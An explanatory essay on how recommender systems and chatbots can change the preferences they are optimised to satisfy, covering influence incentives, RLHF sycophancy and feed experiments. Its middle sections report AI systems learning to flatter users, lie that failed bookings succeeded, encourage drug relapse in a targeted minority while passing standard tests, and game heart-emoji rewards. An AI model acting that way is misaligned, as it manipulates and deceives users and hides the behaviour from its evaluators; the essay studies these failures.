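# Preferences shaped by the AI systems that satisfy them

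## What does it mean for AI to shape the preferences it satisfies?

Recommendation systems, chatbots and AI assistants give people things they want, such as films, answers, products and company. They can also change what people want. A video feed that detects that someone likes chess also determines how much chess that person sees, and tastes strengthen or weaken with exposure. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers who have worked on this problem share the difficulty that the most common test of a service, whether people get what they want, is hard to interpret once the service has influenced what they want.

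An AI system could become very good at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow" (Ruan, 2026, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*), so abundance could grow without lives getting better. This possibility challenges the assumption behind many hopes for an age of AI abundance that a world able to meet everyone's wants would be a good one.

Nora comes home tired most evenings and lets an AI assistant pick what she watches.

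### Four things people call a preference

A preference is a person's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it concerns value rather than fact, belongs to someone, and always compares one thing with another. Ranking tonight's documentary above tonight's thriller is a preference in this sense, but simply liking documentaries is not.

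Evidence about a person's ranking can conflict. Nora *chooses* the reality show at the top of the assistant's list, but if a friend asks, she *says* she would rather watch documentaries. She *enjoys* the first half-hour of the show and very little of the second. Thinking it over on Sunday, she *endorses* a life with fewer evenings like this and wishes she did not want the next episode so much. That wish is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have.

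Economists have relied heavily on choice to study preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without mentioning mental states, an approach called revealed preference. Critics reply that a preference is a state of mind, and that the actions people choose also depend on their beliefs. For example, Nora may skip a film she would love because she thinks it lasts three hours.

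AI developers adopted the economists' habit of inferring preferences from behaviour when they built recommender systems. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) report in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that platforms had largely stopped relying on users' own ratings, because ratings predicted behaviour less well than past behaviour did. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Developers can't tell from a log of Nora's choice whether she picked the reality show because she likes it, because she was tired, or because her sister watches it too.

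### Getting what one prefers as a measure of how well things go

Preference satisfaction is the standard by which a person's life, or a society, goes better the more people get what they prefer. Its appeal is partly practical. Vilfredo Pareto argued a century ago that social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things, since nobody could measure quantities of pleasure accurately. The standard also has political appeal, because a government or company that defers to preferences needs no theory of the good life. It can let people judge for themselves whether to spend an evening at the opera or playing darts. Ruan, who wants to replace the standard, concedes that this restraint protects pluralism.

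Few philosophers defend the unqualified view that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, because people sometimes want things out of error or spite. The usual fix is to filter ("launder") the preferences, or to replace them with those the person would have after calm and fully informed deliberation. But somebody then has to determine which preferences survive, which brings back the paternalism the standard was meant to avoid. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) take the more cautious view that preferences are only evidence of welfare, and that satisfying them does not constitute it. Preferences are good evidence when people are looking after their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well.

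Either way, people who use the standard usually assume that wants exist before anyone tries to satisfy them. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, traces this "axiom of exogenous preferences" to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine men springing out of the earth fully grown, like mushrooms. Bowles objects that markets, firms and other economic institutions help shape the people who live in them. If a policy changes what people want, an economist who ignores the change can neither predict the policy's effects accurately nor evaluate them coherently.

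When we judge a process, institution or system by how well it satisfies preferences, a preference is endogenous if it depends on what we are judging. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith asked whether satisfying a want counts for much if the producer created that want.

### The loop between person and provider

Parents, schools and advertisers all form wants. An AI provider, meaning the system together with the company that trains and runs it, stands in an unusually tight relation to the person. In Nora's case it goes round like this:

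1. The assistant estimates her tastes from what she has watched, skipped and rated.
2. It uses the estimate to pick tonight's programme.
3. It records how satisfied she seems: whether she finished, whether she let the next episode run, whether she pressed the thumbs-up.
4. The evening leaves something behind in Nora. She has grown fond of a cast, or used to short episodes, or a little out of practice with slow films.
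5. Tomorrow's estimate draws on the behaviour of this slightly different Nora.

When AI shapes the preferences it satisfies, one system learns what a person wants, provides it, measures their satisfaction and changes what they want next, and it repeats this every evening. An advertiser in the 1950s could change what people wanted, but could do the other three things only roughly and late. Franklin and colleagues describe behaviour and preference as each causing the other, and warn that a recommender acting through this mutual influence can set off a runaway feedback loop.

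A little arithmetic shows what this does to the measurement. Suppose that in January Nora gives the assistant's documentaries 6 out of 10, and that by December she gives its reality shows 9. The score has risen by three points. Write J for her January standard and D for her December standard. Then

D(show) − J(documentary) = [J(show) − J(documentary)] + [D(show) − J(show)]

The difference between the two January scores is the change in service by the standard she started with. The difference between the two scores for the show is the change in the standard. If Nora would have given the reality shows a 3 in January, the service got worse by three points and her standard moved by six. The provider's records contain only the total, plus three, which looks like a success. (Even this sum supposes that a 6 means the same thing in both months, which is doubtful.)

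An AI system can change a person's preferences without anyone intending it. Bowles notes that long-lasting economic relationships give the parties both the motive and the means to modify each other's preferences, deliberately or unwittingly, in a way that buying fruit from a stall does not. A nightly assistant is closer to a lifelong employer than to a fruit stall. Recent theory treats the deliberate case separately. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) re-examines the First Welfare Theorem, which holds that competitive markets, under certain conditions, reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. The theorem assumes that the agents whose preferences define welfare are the ones who choose, and that everything else is an instrument. That assumption can fail when an AI system shapes people's preferences while acting for them. A companion paper on the Second Welfare Theorem, also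 titled *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), defines a "manipulation externality" as one agent strategically altering the process that generates another's preferences. This is a narrower concept than an endogenous preference, because Nora's taste can shift without anyone strategically changing it.

### Changed beliefs, changed choices, changed preferences

People's choices can change without their preferences changing. Suppose Nora stops watching thrillers. She may have read that this year's are dull, which changed her beliefs about them. Her AI assistant may have moved them to the third screen of the menu, and she no longer scrolls that far, so only her choices changed. Or she may now rank thrillers lower than she would have before, given the same information and menu. Her preference has changed only in this last case, and much of the evidence about AI influence does not show this kind of change.

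Some economists have doubted that preferences ever change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, combined with changes in information, prices and income, could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. Economists then largely dropped the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that they dropped it too quickly, because models in which only beliefs change operate under fairly strong constraints, and because ideas such as refining one's taste or curbing an appetite make little sense if tastes never change.

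Bowles offers a usable test for distinguishing a new preference from new behaviour. A new preference still explains what a person does outside the setting that produced it. We could apply this test to Nora by seeing what she watches in a hotel with an ordinary television and no assistant.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that when people delegate decisions to agents built on large language models, the resulting choices are less distinctive and less diverse than those people make for themselves. But the agents made those choices, so people's own tastes may have stayed as varied as before.

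*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that 70.1% of participants assigned to chat with an AI in its laboratory studies later chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. Over 28 days of five-minute conversations with an AI, the share preferring AI for personal conversations rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share preferring a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. This is a shift in stated preference, not just in one choice. It could still partly reflect a change in belief, since some participants may have expected the AI to be useless and found it decent.

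Formal work on AI often merges these categories on purpose. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models each person as having a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate what the AI does. Merging them is reasonable for studying what a system gains by changing people. It is less helpful for judging the change, because correcting Nora's mistake about a film's length is very different from wearing down her patience for long films.

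### People partly construct their preferences by choosing

It would be easy to picture an untouched Nora, with a complete ranking of programmes in her head, whom the assistant then corrupts. Psychology gives little support to that picture. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people's rankings depended on how the experimenter asked for them. In one, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players considered two bets:

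- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5.

The safer bet and the long shot are each worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. People pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the size of the prize when pricing, so the way they were asked affected which bet they favoured. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with an experiment that addressed thirteen possible flaws, but they reproduced it. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, whereas Nora faces no penalty for ranking the same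 two shows differently on Tuesday and Thursday.

Choosing something also seems to make people like it more. In the standard experiment, people rate some objects, choose between two of them, then rate them all again, and the chosen object's rating rises. Critics showed in 2010 that the method could produce this result even if tastes stayed fixed, because the choice may reveal which object the person slightly preferred all along. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that correct this flaw, with 2,191 participants, and still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

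Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found that choosing had no effect on preferences in a large preregistered experiment with real money. They steered people into taking or rejecting a lottery by pairing it with one that was plainly worse or plainly better, then had them choose between that lottery and a new one. People were no more likely to choose lotteries they had previously taken than lotteries they had rejected. This result is compatible with choice changing preferences in other settings if choosing mainly affects preferences that are vague to begin with. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, read the psychological literature the same way. Preferences about what to watch for an evening may be vaguer than preferences between lotteries, because a lottery has exact odds and payoffs.

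Choosing for ourselves may change our preferences more than having a system choose for us. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still rated holiday destinations higher three years after picking them, but only if they had picked for themselves and not on a computer's instruction. Studies disagree about how long such changes last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, which used photographs of faces, found no difference in ratings after two weeks. If the holiday result holds, an assistant that lets Nora choose from three titles would change her taste more, through the effect of choosing, than one that starts a film without asking. Mere exposure would affect her taste in both cases, since repetition can create a liking without any choice.

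It is normal for preferences to be influenced. Before Nora had the assistant, her tastes came from her parents, her friends and what was on television when she was twelve, and even a menu in alphabetical order would influence her. How a provider influences preferences, and which preferences result, therefore matter more than whether it influences them.

### Three routes and two feared outcomes

Ruan names the main ways AI shapes preferences. One is engagement, in which a platform learns what keeps people watching or coming back and supplies more of it. Another is persuasion, in which a conversational system gives a person reasons, or things that feel like reasons, tailored to them. Convenience is the hardest to notice, because the system only has to remove effort. Staying in gets easier for Nora each month, and at some point, though nobody has argued her out of going to the cinema, she stops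 thinking of it as something she likes.

People who worry about where preferences end up have two different outcomes in mind. One is that wants might freeze because the provider keeps supplying and reinforcing existing preferences until they stop developing. Carroll and colleagues call a version of this "reward lock-in", and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant which anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow. The other is that wants might drift gradually in a direction nobody chose. The main concern is drift toward whatever is easiest to satisfy, since a system rewarded for future satisfaction does well if people come to want what it can readily supply. Both can happen to the same person. Nora could watch the same genre for ten years while slowly losing her tolerance for anything longer than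 twenty minutes.

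## Why would a system trained to satisfy people have an incentive to change them?

The best-known version of this worry comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Social media companies usually design their content-selection algorithms to maximise clicks. Such an algorithm can learn what each user likes to click on and supply it, but Russell argued that it can score higher by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He makes the same argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he suggests that the effect may be adding to polarisation in many countries.

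Russell argues that an objective can reward a system for changing people, and that the algorithms people use every day do change them. The first claim is mathematical and can be settled fairly cleanly, but the second depends on evidence that is much less complete.

### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action at each step and receives a number, its reward. Over many rounds, training makes the actions that led to high total reward more frequent. Engineers choose what earns reward, but not how the system earns it. Suppose Nora's assistant gets a point each time she finishes an episode. Training will then favour anything that gets her to the end, which could mean better recommendations, shorter episodes, or starting the next one when she is too tired to turn it off.

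Engineers also choose the horizon, which is how far ahead the system counts reward. With a horizon of one step, only tonight's point counts, but over a year the assistant can gain reward overall from an evening that Nora dislikes, provided that it leads her to give higher scores later.

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. A fixed reward function works for chess, where a win is always worth the same. Using one for Nora means assuming that watching reality television will never change what she thinks of it.

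### Letting the person's scores move

Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, drop that assumption. Their model adds a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, such as their beliefs and moods. The reward function, R_θ, depends on that state, so the same programme can score 3 under one θ and 9 under another. The system's actions can change both θ and the outside world.

Once θ can move, "maximise the reward" is an incomplete instruction, because it leaves open which θ does the scoring. An obvious answer is to let people score each moment as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

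U = Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the system's action, θₜ is the person's cognitive state, and H is the horizon. A system can raise this sum either by serving the current θ better or by moving θ to a value that gives higher scores, and both count equally. The objective still seems respectful, since nobody overrules Nora's present judgement in favour of an older or wiser one. It is also close to what a recommender system maximises when trained by reinforcement learning on clicks, because each click comes from the user as she is at the time.

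Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob starts out hating the idea and scores the first exposure at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and as one he scores every further exposure at +100. If the system stops, he reverts to his old self. Taking the value of leaving him alone as zero, the totals are:

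| Steps counted | Always expose Bob | Always leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +100 | 0 |
| 10 | +800 | 0 |

Over two steps the system breaks even. With a horizon of three or more, it does best by pushing conspiracy theories at Bob for as long as it runs. (A table in the paper's appendix lists Bob's case as one where influence pays at every horizon. That looks like a slip, since a system that counted only one step would lose 100 points.)

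If the scores are right, the converted Bob is more satisfied than the original Bob, so one could argue that the system ought to convert him. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding up the scores assumes a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers dispute. Either Bob could also game the scores. If the original Bob knew how the sum worked, he could protect himself from conversion by rating the first exposure at minus a million. The converted Bob could then inflate his own ratings in reply, and there is no obvious point at which they would stop.

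A proof that an objective rewards changing people does not show that it rewards harming them, because the same structure can also describe something benign. In another of the paper's examples, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired user to exercise. The user resents the nudges while tired but welcomes them once energised, and many readers who sided with the original Bob will side with the trainer here.

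In both cases the objective has an influence incentive, which means that changing the person is part of the best way to score well. Carroll and colleagues define this by comparing the course that θ takes under the system with the course it would have taken if the system had done nothing. The incentive is present if the two courses differ under every best-scoring policy. The definition deliberately includes side effects, so it applies even when neither the company nor the system is aiming at the change.

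### When changing someone pays

Bob's numbers are invented, but the paper's Theorem 1 gives a general condition for the incentive to change someone. It concerns a person with two possible cognitive states, original and changed, and a system that can irreversibly change the person by taking one particular action. If the system could get a higher long-run average score per step from the changed person, by some fixed margin, than the best it can get without ever changing them, then for a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

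The reason is that the system pays for the change once and collects the gain at every later step. Take Nora's scores again: 6 for a documentary, 3 for a reality show by her January standard, and 9 for the same show by her December standard. Suppose that thirty evenings of reality shows are enough to convert her. Over H evenings, converting her earns the assistant

30 × 3 + (H − 30) × 9 = 9H − 180

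points, while sticking to documentaries earns 6H. The two are equal at H = 60. An assistant that plans for fifty evenings leaves Nora's taste alone, and one that plans for a year converts her and finishes 915 points ahead. By her January standard, she has had a year of threes.

The theorem's conditions are narrow. Real people have more than two states of mind, they relapse and recover, and their reactions are not deterministic. Bob doesn't meet the conditions either, because he reverts when the exposure stops, although much the same arithmetic applies to him. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which training may never produce.

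The condition on averages still shows where to expect trouble. A system can gain a lot by changing people who are hard to please or whose tastes the catalogue serves badly, but nothing by changing people it already satisfies completely.

### Why a short horizon is not a cure

Shortening the horizon so that a system counts only the next click does not necessarily stop it from changing people. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender that can show either news or clickbait. A user who still trusts the feed gives clickbait the higher immediate score, then becomes disillusioned and scores the recommendations lower from then on. A system with a one-step horizon shows clickbait to every trusting user because the disillusionment comes after that step, so it changes them for the worse without planning to.

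A longer horizon helps in this case. A system that counts later visits shows news until the last step, then shows clickbait because there are no later visits to harm. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Some kinds of influence take many steps, and a system can discover them in training only if its horizon is long enough. Clickbait works in one step, while forming a habit may take weeks. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, which makes addiction-forming strategies possible and profitable.

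The incentive to influence people can appear as the horizon lengthens, then disappear as it lengthens further. In an example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an engineer who checked the system at 5 steps and again at 20 would miss the incentive.

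Scoring everything by the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either, since it can give the system an incentive to stop those preferences from developing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find serious drawbacks in each.

### Training on approval

Chatbots learn from approval more than from clicks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then use its predictions to train the chatbot. People judge the answers after reading them, when the answers may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues therefore place standard RLHF close to an objective that evaluates the whole interaction by the preferences the person has at the end. Anything that makes people rate an answer more highly earns reward, and that may include a compliment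 as well as a correct answer.

Researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy, meaning that the chatbot affirms what the user believes even when the belief is false. Training can make it worse. Suppose that before this stage a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in 80%, and that the predicted reward for agreeing is one point higher. In the standard idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Agreement rises from 20% to about 40% with β = 1, and to about 65% with β = 2. A chatbot that began by agreeing only 1% of the time would still be below 3% at β = 1, so a model that already corrects the false belief reliably has some protection.

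Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result that training increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. They trace such gaps to the people who supply the comparisons, some of whom favour agreement. In their computational experiments, the gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration tested. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. This remedy relies on the user's belief being false, so it would not help with Nora's taste in television, where there is no fact for the assistant to get wrong.

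If one reply can change the person who rates the next, training on approval gives the system an incentive to influence that person. Flattery doesn't require such a change, since a sycophantic chatbot may simply be satisfying the preferences the user already has.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built a setting of this kind. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had it talk to users simulated by language models. The users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the researchers retrained the model on those ratings, and the cycle repeated. In one scenario, users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave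 out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. As in Bob's case, the reward came from users after they had changed.

Other scenarios produced cruder behaviour. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users to return to drugs or violence when they wanted that encouragement. When only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behave properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

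Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by mixing safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour mostly persisted. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

The ratings in these experiments came from software that the researchers had instructed to be exploitable, and they concede that the smoking scenario is unrealistic. They also trained over only one or two turns of conversation. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the slow conversion that Theorem 1 describes, but they show that a language model can learn to exploit its users within a very short horizon,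 much as the clickbait recommender does.

### From an incentive to a product

Even if all of this is right, it may not describe anything on the market. An optimal policy in a two-state model is very different from a real feed. Changing someone's tastes is slow and uncertain, and a company will often gain more by getting better at guessing what the person already likes. Carroll and colleagues themselves treat it as an open question whether recommender systems in use have discovered harmful long-term strategies. Some of those systems optimise only for the short term, which rules out slow strategies but not clickbait.

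There is more evidence for chatbots, because companies have published what happened when they trained them on users' approval. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI normally combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were probably part of the cause, but OpenAI did not isolate their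 effect.

The update also got past OpenAI's checks before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a later New York Times investigation, says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when trials showed users coming back. The problem was the same as with clickbait. OpenAI's first statement, posted on its user forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

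Meta ran a cleaner experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, then trained versions of the chatbot to get more hearts. They gave hearts either a modest or a heavy weight alongside helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of these versions or to an otherwise identical one that had not trained on hearts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the modest weight and by 28% with the heavy one. These changes are small in absolute terms because only about one reply in a thousand got a heart to begin with.

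The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heavily weighted version also began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, exploiting the fact that people in the training data had often given hearts at the end of a conversation. This cut conversations short, which a company trying to hold people's attention would be unlikely to want. The experiment did not test whether users' preferences had changed.

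The most extensive evidence on what users approve of comes from an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief because of the AI, but well below average where users had acted on the AI's words or judgements, often with regret. Users seem to give lower ratings to influence they notice. The comparison doesn't measure how the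 same users would have rated a different reply, so the higher ratings may partly reflect the kinds of people and problems involved.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether this bias in the ratings carries over into training. They generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, then picked the best using a standard preference model of the kind that supplies the reward in training. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. A provider can thus weaken the incentive created by raw approval by training its reward model to favor honesty and harmlessness as well, although the reward model in this test did not noticeably reduce disempowering replies either.

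Companies also choose between finished models, and may judge them by measures not used in training. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company does check whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the product's key measures of success. People would return to a useful assistant, but also to one that had made them dependent on it. A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies has a horizon of one reply, but a company that chooses models by weekly return rates is selecting for their effects over weeks. This pressure is weaker than in training because the company compares a handful of models rather than millions of replies. It could still favour a model that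 changes its users, even if the model's training never rewarded the change.

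## Do engagement-optimised feeds change what people want?

A system whose objective rewards changing people may not succeed in changing them. Social media and video feeds are the best place to check, because billions of people have used them for years and researchers have run experiments on several. Most of these experiments concern politics, and very few test whether a feed changes someone's taste in television.

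### How a feed turns behaviour into a ranking

A feed is a list of posts or videos that a platform sorts separately for each user. A chronological feed puts the newest posts from the accounts a user follows at the top. In an engagement-optimised feed, a model predicts how likely the user is to react to each item in various ways, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring items first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

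Suppose a feed counts a like as 1 point and a reply as 10. Nora has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. She has a 3% chance of liking an insulting post about a politician she admires, but a 5% chance of replying, so the insulting post scores 0.03 + 0.5 = 0.53 and appears above the photo.

Nora's reply might mean that she wants more posts like this one, or that she wishes nobody had written it. A click is no clearer, since she might open a video out of habit or curiosity.

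### What people engage with and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues measured how much engagement differs from stated preference. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

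People slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. They liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so they were giving extra time to a selection they barely preferred.

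Tweets selected by the algorithm also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). People reported feeling angrier after reading them, and also a little happier.

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets this way, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to rank, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of those, so a platform with a larger pool might do better.

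This study measured exposure, momentary feelings and stated preferences about particular tweets, all at one point in time. It is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want, but it can't show that the feed changed what they wanted.

### Habits that outlasted the payments

The best evidence that using social media changes later demand for it comes from an experiment that did not change how feeds were ranked. Economists call a product habit-forming if using it more today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested whether social media is habit-forming in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

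The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from that time over three weeks, and the group cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If people had cut back only for the money, their use should have returned to normal immediately.

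This passes a version of Bowles's test for a new preference, since the change in behaviour continued after the payments that produced it had stopped. But the change was fading, and about a fifth of the original effect was left at the end. The experiment showed that using the apps less leads people to use them less later. The usual worry is that using them more leads people to use them more later, which is a reasonable inference, but the experiment did not test it.

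Participants understood the habit quite well and accurately predicted the after-effect of the payments. Yet those who learned three weeks in advance that the payments were coming barely cut down beforehand, although doing so would have made the paid weeks easier. Similarly, Nora may scroll tonight even though she knows it makes her more likely to scroll tomorrow.

A separate random group could set daily limits on their own apps, most of which they could not immediately override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests a fairly clear second-order preference for limiting their use.

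Allcott and colleagues used both results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about demand and how quickly habits decay, whereas the usage data come directly from people's phones.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, warn that platforms have changed a great deal since the 2020 experiment, especially with the growth of short videos. They also argue that overuse doesn't make a product harmful overall. They put the cost of self-control problems at roughly $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the value of individual platforms to their users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. One difficulty with this comparison is that economists calculate such values from what people would pay, and a habit raises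 that amount.

In March 2026 Meta and Google lost a landmark case, K.G.M. v. Meta, over whether they had deliberately designed their platforms to be addictive. The experiment cannot show which design features cause the habit, because it varied how long people used the apps. The habit could come from the ranking algorithm, friends' messages or having a phone within reach.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

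To isolate the effect of a feed's ranking, researchers have to change the ranking for some users and not for others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, with 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two, paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed their political views.

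Of these participants, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and news questions. About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. They also gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not detectably change.

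The other 3,759 had been using the algorithm already, and switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm added posts from accounts that users did not follow. It favoured conservative posts, and it favoured political activists over news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so those activists' posts still appear after someone turns the algorithm off. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not switched.

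Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. The researchers' results held up when they adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

It is also unclear how much of the change was in people's preferences. The ordering of political issues is the best candidate because it is a ranking, but someone who has read forty posts about crime may rank crime higher because she now believes there is more of it. Opinions about the investigations and the war in Ukraine also mix belief and evaluation. Following an account is a choice, but it lasts until the person undoes it, so a user might still follow an activist years after losing interest in him.

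A shorter experiment on X did change how people felt about the opposing party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds for ten days, and 1,256 participants finished. X's own algorithm had no detectable effect of this kind in seven weeks, so the experiment shows what a ranking can do when researchers design it to change people's feelings.

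### Experiments that found little change

The best-known null result comes from an experiment during the 2020 US election, in which academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, the political content these users saw changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. The researchers measured these outcomes between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

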